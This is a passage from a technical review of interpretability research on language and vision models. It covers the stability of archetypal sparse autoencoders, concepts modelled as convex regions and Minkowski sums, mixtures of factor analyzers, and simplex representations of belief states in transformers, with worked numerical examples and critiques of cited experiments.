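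An average similarity of about 0.3 between unrelated centers could not by itself produce a stability of 0.927, and Brzozowski and Chung say their main conclusion doesn't depend on this point. They centered the data in the experiments above, which also lets archetypal atoms point in any direction, so these experiments may have tested a weaker constraint than the original code imposed.

They also note that they took the settings from the public example without searching for better ones, and that longer training could change the ranking of the methods. They tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model.

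### Stability without archetypes

Ordinary SAEs can be more stable than they were in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The similarity of 0.836 mentioned earlier, which Nelson and colleagues measured for TopK on DINOv2, also came from random starts. They stress that stability depends heavily on the training recipe. Theirs starts the offset b at a central point of the data and adds a loss to prevent dead atoms.

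Stability also depends on the number of atoms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 atoms five times, and 93.3% of the matched atoms had a similarity above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with about 30% reported for large SAEs. Stability also varies between atoms in the same dictionary. In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), the most strongly used of 4,096 atoms were almost the same across five runs, so an average over all atoms can understate the stability of those that contribute most.

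A better search for codes can also make the learned atoms more consistent between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with an iterative search for each activation's non-negative code, using an l1 penalty. It then refits the non-zero coefficients without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage, and discourages atoms that are active together from becoming too similar. With 12,288 atoms on the image model CLIP, matched atoms in different runs had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for TopK, but training took about ten times as long.

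On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that dictionaries that agreed more across runs were usually closer to the true one (correlation 0.90). This supports using stability as evidence when the runs start independently. But one version of their method reached a similarity of 0.85 on CLIP even though 5,564 of its atoms were near-duplicates, so a stability score needs to be accompanied by a check for redundancy.

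Even if archetypes make the atoms stable, the codes may still be unstable, because a fixed dictionary can allow several equally good sparse codes for one activation.

Others have had poor results with archetypal SAEs. Choi and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they could not get stable enough results. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, report that an archetypal SAE collapsed on Pythia-160M, so that all the words in a family, such as the names of fruits, had the same strongest atom. They suggest that an average of activations cannot isolate one fruit without including some of the others, so training would favor a single atom for the whole family. Their argument is heuristic, and they give little detail about the experiment.

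### What the ablations leave open

Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about benefits other than stability, but they suggest that archetypal atoms may be useful for visualization, for limiting the atoms' lengths, or for tying features to meaningful examples. Apart from the correction Λ, the atoms remain mixtures of real activations no matter how training begins. A researcher can therefore start naming an atom by looking up the cluster centres with the largest weights in it and the images closest to those centres.

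The cause of the gains on the collages and the classifier weights is less clear. Every archetypal SAE in those tests had the constraint, and also had the k-means start if Fel and colleagues used their published procedure. The ablation measured stability and reconstruction but not performance on these benchmarks. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres and testing it on the collages would show whether the k-means start is enough to reach 94.8% accuracy without the constraint.

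## Concepts as regions: convex hulls and their sums

An archetype is a point in activation space, while an atom of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) mainly supplies a direction. Some researchers propose that a network's concepts are also points, or bounded regions around points. An activation would then express a concept by lying close to the concept's point, rather than by having a large coefficient along a direction.

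*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, traces the idea of concepts as regions to Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces in cognitive science. In that theory, a concept is a convex region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. If two objects fall under a concept, so does everything on the straight line between them. Prototypes are the focal points of the region, and membership varies with closeness to them.

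This view differs from the usual one in whether the regions are bounded. Both views give convex regions, since a direction with a threshold picks out a half-space, which is convex.

### Categories as polytopes in a language model

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation x into next-token probabilities. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector g_y, and its probability is proportional to exp(x·g_y). They first apply a linear map that makes the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and apply a compensating map to the activations so that the predictions stay the same.

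A direction v represents the feature "animal" if adding αv to x, for any α > 0, makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not favour one animal over another. Adding αv multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp(α v·(g_dog − g_cat)),

so v must have the same inner product with both. The same holds for all other animal words, and a parallel argument gives the remaining tokens a common value of their own. A suitable choice of origin for the token vectors makes that second value zero.

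The first value then gives the direction a natural length, the one for which v·g_y = ‖v‖² for every animal word. With this length, "animal" is a point, and the category {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} is the convex hull of four such points. According to a poster by Park and colleagues, this polytope is a simplex if the model can give the values of the category any combination of probabilities. Hierarchy appears as right angles, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

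Park and colleagues used Gemma and LLaMA-3 to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. They reported in their conference slides (2025) that the cosine similarities between the vectors reflect the distances between the concepts in WordNet.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that random groups of words also form simplices, and that even untrained token vectors show the same geometry after the linear map. The first objection is correct, because almost any four points in a space of thousands of dimensions are affinely independent and so form the corners of a tetrahedron.

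Kiho Park replied that the contribution was to give the vectors a length, which predicts that the tokens of each category gather at the vertices. Random categories could fail that test. On hierarchy, Park agreed that nested groups of random words also produce right angles. But when the researchers split the data used to estimate the vectors, the right angles remained for the real concepts and not for the shuffled ones. This is fair evidence that the model encodes hierarchy, but it isn't evidence for simplices.

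*Neural collapse* is another reason to expect points at the end of a network. In neural collapse, the activations of each class in a classifier converge on one vertex of a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes this effect and cites work that extends the idea to next-token prediction.

Neither result shows that concepts inside the network are bounded regions. Park and colleagues do not address the earlier layers, and by their definition a larger α always makes animal words more likely, even when it moves the activation far beyond the "animal" vertex.

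### Attention as a convex combination

Fel and colleagues look for bounded regions in the attention mechanism. For each token, an attention head computes a score for every token that token can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights α₁, …, αₙ. The head outputs α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.

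The layer multiplies the output of head h by a matrix W_h and adds up the results:

y = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ W_h vₕⱼ.

Multiplying a weighted average of vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and then averaging with the same weights. So y is a sum of one point from each head's hull. The set of all such sums is the *Minkowski sum* of the hulls, written P ⊕ Q for two hulls P and Q.

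Suppose one head has two values and another has three. After multiplication by the matrices, the values are

- first head: p₁ = (0, 0) and p₂ = (2, 1);
- second head: q₁ = (0, 0), q₂ = (2, 0) and q₃ = (0, 2).

The first head can reach a line segment and the second a triangle. Adding each p to each q gives (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 3). The Minkowski sum is a pentagon with five of these points as its corners, and the remaining point, (2, 1), lies inside it.

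With weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the heads produce (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1), so the layer returns (1.6, 1.5). Weights of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.65, 0, 0.35) give the same output. (Softmax can only approach a weight of zero, but nearby positive weights show the same ambiguity.) If p₂ were (2, 1, 1) and the other values had a third coordinate of zero, the output's third coordinate would equal the weight on p₂. The sum of the two hulls would then be a slanted prism, and each point in it would come from only one set of weights.

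Fel and colleagues prove that the outputs fill the Minkowski sum if each head can produce every possible set of weights. The heads of the DINOv2 model they study can't, because each one scores 261 tokens using queries with only 64 dimensions. The outputs might still fill the sum, since different weights can give the same output, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

Two larger gaps remain between this derivation and a claim about concepts. The value vectors come from the current image, so each image has its own hulls, whereas a dictionary of concepts has to be the same for all images. The activation after a layer also contains the token's earlier activation and the output of an MLP, which the derivation doesn't cover.

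### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that Fel and colleagues propose does assume a fixed dictionary. Take many more atoms than dimensions and divide them into groups T₁, …, T_G, with each atom in exactly one group. Let P_g be the convex hull of the atoms in group g. The *Minkowski representation hypothesis* states that

1. the set of activations is P₁ ⊕ … ⊕ P_G, and
2. each activation is x = Σ_{g∈S} Σ_{i∈T_g} zᵢdᵢ, where S is a set of active groups, much smaller than G, and the coefficients in each active group are non-negative and sum to one.

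For example, the activation for an image patch showing part of a rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions in the image and a mixture of depths. This is the compromise suggested earlier for simplex codes, in which giving more weight to French leaves less for German but doesn't limit the weight on football.

The two conditions aren't quite consistent, because the first takes a point from every group and the second only from a few. If every hull contains the origin, an inactive group can contribute zero, so every sum over a few groups belongs to the full Minkowski sum. But the full sum also contains points that require many groups. For example, if the hulls are segments from the origin along perpendicular directions, their sum is a box, and the corner furthest from the origin requires every segment. Fel and colleagues also describe the activations as a union over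 different selections of groups, which is generally not convex.

If all the atoms are in one group, every activation is a single weighted average of atoms. This is archetypal analysis without the condition that the atoms be averages of data. If each group has only one atom, that atom's weight must be 1, so an active group always contributes the same vector. Giving each group a free scale sᵢ ≥ 0 turns the sum into Σ sᵢdᵢ over the active groups, which is an ordinary sparse non-negative code.

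A free scale isn't necessary if the coefficients have an upper limit s, because a group containing the origin and the scaled atom sdᵢ can contribute any amount of dᵢ from 0 to s. The second condition therefore covers every sparse non-negative code with bounded coefficients. To show that the hypothesis adds anything beyond such codes, one would need to find groups of several atoms whose coefficients sum to a fixed total.

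### Evidence from DINOv2

The motivation came from maps of single images, in which Fel and colleagues coloured each patch by the three main directions of variation among the image's activations. The colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects, even with information about position removed. DINOv2's training compares each output with 128,000 learned prototypes through a softmax, which may encourage mixtures of landmarks, so other models may differ.

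Fel and colleagues then ran three tests on the last layer. In the first, they connected pairs of tokens with a straight line and with the shortest path through a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. The straight lines soon moved away from the data, while the graph paths stayed close. They count this as evidence for the first condition.

The comparison between straight lines and graph paths is at best neutral evidence for a Minkowski sum. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so it contains every straight line between two of its points. If activations filled such a sum densely, there would be no gaps for the lines to cross. A union of these sums over different groups could have gaps, but so could almost any curved or clustered set. The graph paths stay near the data by construction, because they step from one real token to the next.

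In the second test, archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image had a lower error than an SAE. Fel and colleagues find this striking because archetypal analysis is much more constrained. Its reconstructions must lie in the convex hull of the observed tokens.

The comparison is unfair, however, because the SAE's 32,000 atoms must work for every image, while Fel and colleagues fitted the archetypes to each image separately. Ten archetypes supply 7,680 new numbers for an image with 261 tokens. Weighted averages of ten points also lie in a flat of at most nine dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) would find the best such flat for the image, so it would do at least as well without any convexity. The result shows that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional flat, as the smooth maps already suggested. A better test would measure how much worse archetypes are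 than PCA with nine dimensions, and whether archetypes from one image can reconstruct the tokens of others.

The third test measured which archetypes have large coefficients on the same tokens. After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks, while the codes of the 32,000-atom SAE showed little sign of them. Blocks are expected if the atoms come in groups, but they would also appear if the tokens fell into ordinary clusters, with patches of sky using some archetypes and patches of dog using others. Under the hypothesis, a single token should also draw on several groups at once, with coefficients that sum to a fixed total in each group.

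Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that several other geometries could produce the same patterns. They present the hypothesis as a refinement of the view that features are directions.

### Different groups, same activations

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations may not determine the groups. Fel and colleagues explain this with the *support function* of a set X, which gives the furthest extent of X in each direction u:

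h_X(u) = the largest value of u·x for x in X.

The furthest point of a Minkowski sum in any direction is the sum of the furthest points of its parts, so the support function of P ⊕ Q is h_P + h_Q. Splitting a set into parts therefore means writing its support function as a sum of support functions, and there are often many ways to do this. Their proof is too general, because it subtracts one support function from another and the difference need not be a support function. A triangle, for instance, splits only into smaller triangles of the same shape. Examples still show that some sets can be split in more than one way.

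Their own example is a rectangle, the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, each of which one can cut into shorter segments. That ambiguity is mild, since the directions stay the same. A hexagon is more troubling. The one with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1) is the sum of two triangles,

- one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and
- one with corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

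It is also the sum of three segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and from (0, 1) to (1, 0). One cannot tell from its shape alone whether the network represents two concepts with three values each or three concepts with two values each.

The positions of the atoms are also ambiguous. If two groups are always active together, adding a vector to every atom of the first and subtracting it from every atom of the second does not change the sum of their contributions, because the weights in each group sum to one.

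How often different activations occur can settle some of these cases. Suppose every activation in the hexagon is a sum of pure values, chosen independently and with equal chances. With two triangles, three of the nine combinations land on (1, 1), so a third of the activations would be at that point. With three segments, two of the eight combinations land there, so a quarter would be. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and activations of earlier layers instead, which show how the network assembled the sum.

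### Steering towards a landmark

Fel and colleagues predict that if a concept is a landmark, adding a larger multiple of a direction will steer the model more strongly only until the activation reaches the landmark. Pushing further would take the activation away from anything the model normally produces. They suggest this could explain why steering with SAE atoms stops helping, or starts to do harm, at high strengths.

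The usual view that concepts are directions can also explain this, because a large enough push in any direction takes an activation out of its normal range. The two views differ more clearly on the best steps from different starting points, which are parallel if concepts are directions but converge on one place if they are landmarks. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, steering should also replace only one group's contribution, because moving the whole activation towards "rabbit" would erase the information about position and depth along with the previous animal.

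### Regions with local directions

The *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which Shafran and colleagues apply to language models in *From Directions to Regions*, combines landmarks with directions. It divides activation space into K regions. Region k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k, whose R columns are the main directions in which activations vary around the centre. The model of an activation from region k is

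x = μ_k + W_k c + noise,

where the entries of c are independent and normally distributed, so they can have either sign. For a new activation, Bayes' theorem gives the probability r_k that it came from region k, and the reconstruction is

x ≈ Σ_k r_k (μ_k + W_k c_k).

The probabilities r_k are a simplex code over the regions. In practice one region tends to get nearly all the weight, so the code is near a vertex and the method resembles clustering with a local correction. Unlike the Minkowski hypothesis, it doesn't add up several groups. Its regions are fuzzy ellipsoids without corners. Rotating the columns of W_k doesn't change the model, so the data determine the subspace they span but not the individual directions.

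Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with R = 10. Moving activations towards the centre of one region made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, and that region's local directions favoured narrower themes such as fantasy or detective stories. A concept can spread over several regions. For 61% of the regions they checked, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme.

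One benchmark tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a given variable, such as the continent of a place or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is how accurately changing that part changes the model's answer. DAS, in the last column, is supervised.

| model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
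| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every variable. Part of this advantage may come from the data, since Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs, with at most 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training examples. For the three geographical variables, a model with a single region did as well as the mixture, so dividing the space into regions didn't help. The division was essential for the answer position, where a single region scored about 35 on both models. Using only the regions' centres cut Gemma's score on this variable from 80 to 39.

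The steering experiments compare landmarks with directions more directly. Shafran and colleagues moved activations partway to a region's centre, from x to (1 − α)x + αμ_k, and graded the resulting text for the concept and fluency. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of SAE atoms. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, though layer 8 was an exception. A written instruction in the prompt did better than either method.

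They also swapped the two methods' steps on one layer of Gemma. Adding a multiple of the centre, instead of moving towards it, halved the average score from 0.24 to 0.12, out of a maximum of 2. For SAE atoms, moving towards the atom scored 0.18 and adding it scored 0.20, which is well within the noise. We would expect the drop for centres if they are landmarks. But a centre also contains whatever all activations have in common, and adding it repeatedly exaggerates that part. Adding the difference between the centre and the average activation would be a fairer test of the direction.

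The prompt was only "I think that", so the move had little content to erase. Moving halfway to a centre replaces half of the activation with an average, and the resulting loss would be easier to see in the middle of a long document. Texts steered with MFA were also somewhat less fluent on Gemma, scoring 0.84–0.90 compared with 0.97–1.00 for SAE atoms.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of an MFA decomposition was interpretable, measured by the lengths of its parts, compared with 29% for SAEs. An MFA decomposition has only two parts, a centre and a local offset, whereas an SAE's has many. The standards also differed, since people judged the offset by whether an activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept with it, while a language model judged an SAE atom by whether an existing description fitted the token.

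The reconstruction results are mixed. At layer 8 of Llama, Shafran and colleagues report an error of 0.004–0.005 for MFA and 0.023 for the SAE, which contradicts their statement that SAEs had the lower error in every setting. MFA with 32,000 regions also had a slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma, while the SAEs did better at the other two layers. Replacing each activation with the nearest k-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of MFA, so the local directions capture structure that the centres alone miss.

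## Simplices that represent probabilities

In an autoencoder with simplex codes, the encoder is designed to make the coefficients sum to one, so they would do so even if the activations were random numbers. But a simplex can also come from the model itself. A network that has to infer which of several situations a text describes needs a probability for each, and these probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. If the activations represent them linearly, part of each activation should lie in a simplex with one corner per situation.

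Small transformers trained on artificial data do represent probabilities in this way. The evidence for large language models is much thinner.

### Updating a belief

A *hidden Markov model* is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible token at every step. Its next state depends only on its current one. A common test case, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. With one choice of settings, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2.

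Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state. The best they can do is to keep a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a token as

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT),

where η is the old belief, written as a row, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting that token.

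Before any token, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is A. The possible move leaves the three equal probabilities unchanged. Multiplying them by the chance that each state emits A gives (0.2, 0.067, 0.067), and dividing by the total gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If B follows, the possible move first changes the probabilities to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Multiplying them by the chance that each state emits B, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and dividing by the total gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

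A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), one for each state. The point is the average of the corners, weighted by the probabilities, so the probabilities are its barycentric coordinates.

| tokens so far | belief in states 1, 2, 3 | position in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.29) |
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.17) |
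| A, A | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.20, 0.11) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.60, 0.15) |
| B, A | (0.51, 0.32, 0.17) | (0.40, 0.15) |

The first A moves the point from the centre towards corner 1, and a B then moves it back across the triangle towards corner 2. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences produces an intricate fractal, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident.

### Recovering the triangle

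Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They computed the exact belief for every input sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the network's 64-entry activations. The predicted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal. Regression with an offset makes the three predicted values sum to one because the true values do, but the predictions can still include negative values or fall in the wrong part of the triangle.

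The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and plotted its predictions for the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the predictions fell near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the triangle could be a by-product of predicting the next token. The researchers tested this with a second process, in which every third token depends on the two before it. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this, because the last layer can drop distinctions that no longer affect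 the next token.

Reading a belief from activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They shifted the activation so the regression would read a different belief, then measured how far the network's output was from the prediction implied by that belief.

| method | error in reading beliefs | error after intervention |
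|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| directions trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression predicted the beliefs most accurately, but changing the activation along its directions barely affected the output. Ordinary regression weights each direction by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance, so it can give large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. Its success is good evidence that the network uses a plane of beliefs, though not the one that ordinary regression finds. The intervention was just before the output, so it doesn't test whether earlier layers use the beliefs too.

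An untrained network is another necessary control. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes and recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. Transformers with random weights did about as well, and so did a regression on the last four tokens. A high R² alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to represent beliefs, although in the Mess3 experiment the error did fall during training.

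### How attention constrains the updates

Bayesian updating handles the tokens in order and multiplies the old belief by the new evidence. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the update that remains possible if each contribution depends on only one token:

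belief = π + Σₛ (belief given only token s − π),

where π is the belief before any token, here (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If q is the probability of moving to each other state, a Mess3 token that lies n positions back contributes (1 − 3q)ⁿ times as much as a new one.

For the tokens A, B with q = 0.15, A's contribution has shrunk to 0.55 × (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), and B contributes (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13). Adding both to π gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), compared with the exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

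Piotrowski and colleagues found that, in one-layer transformers, the activations after attention formed the fractal that this formula predicts. The MLP then transformed it into the fractal of exact beliefs. The attention weights also decayed with distance at about the predicted rate.

The entries of an additive belief always sum to one, but some can be negative, which puts the belief outside the simplex. The formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14) for the same two tokens with the earlier network's settings, where q is 0.05 and a state emits its own token with probability 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues report that the formula fits the activations less well when that probability exceeds 0.6.

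The network's attention weights also can't be negative. If q is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3q is negative, so a token's contribution should change sign with each step back. A transformer with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the geometry. With two heads, it learned contributions that pointed in opposite directions, just as a non-negative code needs two opposite atoms to represent a signed coefficient.

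### Several beliefs at once

A text usually leaves several variables uncertain at once. A single simplex covering every combination of their values needs many dimensions. For example, five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, which require a simplex with 242 dimensions, while five separate triangles, one for each variable, need 10 dimensions in total.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes running in parallel, with each token encoding the output of all five. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would need 135. The processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes. The activations are therefore close to a Minkowski sum with one part per process, much like the structure that Fel and colleagues proposed for DINOv2.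 Two of the parts are discs rather than simplices, because the states of those processes are not ordinary probabilities.

Representing beliefs separately loses no information if each token can update them independently. Randomly replacing some tokens made the beliefs correlated, so separating them made predictions worse. The networks still learned the separate, 10-dimensional representation first and added dimensions only later in training. Such beliefs change with almost every token, which could explain some of the frequently active atoms in SAEs.

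*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) reports a search for separate variables in ten existing language models. The language and topic of the texts changed on different schedules, and the researchers tried to read the number of sentences since each change from the activations. Removing the plane for the language count eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for that count and less than 3% for the topic count. The two planes were far from perpendicular, with a smallest angle of 54°, and moving activations within the language plane had no consistent effect on the text the models predicted. The experiment supports separate representation but not simplices that represent probabilities, because the counts aren't probabilities.

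### A search in Gemma-2-9B

For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore searched for simplices without specifying what they should represent. The search used a public SAE with 16,384 atoms, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and went as follows:

1. Divide the atoms into 512 or 768 clusters, so that the atoms of each cluster lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.
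2. For each token, add up the contributions of one cluster's atoms and ignore the rest of the activation.
3. Fit these partial activations with AANet, a neural network version of archetypal analysis, using two to seven vertices.
4. Keep clusters with at least three vertices for which adding another vertex brings little further improvement.

Levinson selected 13 clusters for further tests. They contained 4 to 26 atoms each, and all but two had three vertices. Only three clusters made from random groups of atoms passed the same screening, and Levinson used these as controls.

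Levinson regards this difference as a sign of real structure, but it may only reflect the clustering, which deliberately groups atoms near a low-dimensional subspace. AANet also produces simplex coordinates for any data, and its curved decoder can fit shapes that aren't simplices, so at this stage the analyst is still imposing the simplex.

### When atoms tile a region

The main alternative explanation is that the atoms *tile* a region, each covering a different part of it. Bhalla and colleagues show that SAE atoms can tile a curved set of activations, each responding to its own range of values. Suppose one atom is active on first-person text, another on second-person text and a third on third-person text. AANet could place them at the corners of a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of them.

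Levinson tests for this artifact with *barycentric prediction*. For each cluster, the test takes the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most and predicts each log-probability both from the simplex coordinates and from the best single atom in the cluster. Levinson reasons that the coordinates should predict better only if the cluster represents a real mixture, because if the atoms merely tile a region, the best atom should already contain all the useful information.

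The test ran separately on activations near the vertices and in the interior of the simplex. Three of the 13 clusters passed near the vertices and four passed in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one. The next table shows how often the coordinates beat the best atom.

| cluster | suggested vertices | near vertices | interior | steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% | not tested |
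| 512_229 | simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | function words, content nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | third, first and second person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| three controls | none | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

No control passed. (One caption mentions a control that passed in the interior, but the listed results and the main text show none.)

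The test doesn't rule out tiling, because it compares a set of coordinates with a single atom's activation. Suppose three atoms are active on separate, equally common kinds of text, and a token's log-probability is −3 on the first kind, −2 on the second and −1 on the third. The coordinates are always (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and they predict the log-probability perfectly. The best single atom can only separate one kind of text from the other two, which gives an R² of 0.75, so the coordinates predict better even though no two atoms are ever active together. Comparing the coordinates with all the cluster's atoms together would be a fairer test.

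The interior results are harder to explain in this way, because points there must involve several atoms or a weakly active one. In the interior of cluster 512_181, the coordinates explained 24% of the variance and the best atom explained 16%. But two free coordinates can carry more information than one atom even if they aren't probabilities. Levinson also suggests that this cluster's 26 atoms may combine several overlapping distinctions.

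Three controls are too few to support a strong contrast. If five passes were assigned at random among the 16 clusters, all three controls would still fail 29% of the time. Two of the controls also had 47 and 51 atoms, far more than any real cluster. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, come from comparing 50 tokens within one cluster, so they don't show that real clusters differ from controls.

### Steering towards a vertex

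Levinson also pushed activations towards each vertex and had a second language model judge whether the resulting text matched that vertex's description. Cluster 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419, but a control scored 0.358, higher than the other seven real clusters tested. Each score is the best of nine combinations of strength and duration, which biases the scores upward for both real clusters and controls.

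Levinson stresses that 768_596 is the only cluster where prediction and steering agree. But it was also the only one of the five successful clusters that was tested with steering, because the other four didn't have enough vertices with recognisable descriptions.

The "second person" vertex of 768_596 is poorly identified too. The judge recognised its text with a score of only 0.069, even without steering, although 78% of the near-vertex examples lay close to it. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex that may represent the model's default state. Steering worked between the other two vertices, with scores of 0.667 and 0.429.

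This cluster looks like a case of tiling. A single atom supplies 97% or more of the cluster's activity at each vertex, and the coordinates lose their advantage in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Another language model had described the three dominant atoms as programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which don't obviously match the third, first and second person.

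Levinson had first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five known processes. The method found a separate cluster for each, but regression from the clusters to the true beliefs had an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. These figures come from the best settings, which Levinson could identify because the true beliefs were known. Settings for Gemma can't be chosen this way because there are no known true beliefs to compare against.

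### What would confirm a belief

Confirming that a simplex represents beliefs would require text for which the correct probabilities are known. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes one way to make such text. Jerpelea steered a language model along one of eight SAE directions as it wrote ordinary text, switching at random times to a neighbouring direction on a ring. This made it possible to compute the exact probability of each direction at every token. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text represented the probabilities with an R² of 0.49. A control trained on text with the same eight directions but no ring reached 0.41, so most of the score came from identifying the current direction, and the rest from predicting which direction was likely to come next.

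The coordinates should also predict word probabilities between the vertices. If a model gives probability ½ to each of two states, and a word has probability 0.6 in one and 0.06 in the other, the word's overall probability should be 0.33. Levinson's test is linear in log-probabilities, which would give 0.19. Fitting probabilities instead would match the belief hypothesis more closely.

Researchers can also test this prediction by intervening on the activations. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from three random processes and found that the activations were close to weighted averages of three vectors, one per process. The weights followed the correct probabilities as more tokens arrived. They then replaced the weights with random points of the simplex. For one kind of process,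 this reduced the divergence between the output and the corresponding mixture of predictions from 0.23 to 0.06. With the wrong vertices in the same plane, the divergence was still 0.14 to 0.20, so the positions of the vertices mattered, not just the plane.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model read up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on that persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They call this qualitative evidence because the correct probabilities are unknown and they didn't intervene on the weights.

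*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when language models estimate the mean and spread of a series of numbers, their estimates lie on curved surfaces. A model may therefore have beliefs even if researchers find no flat simplex.
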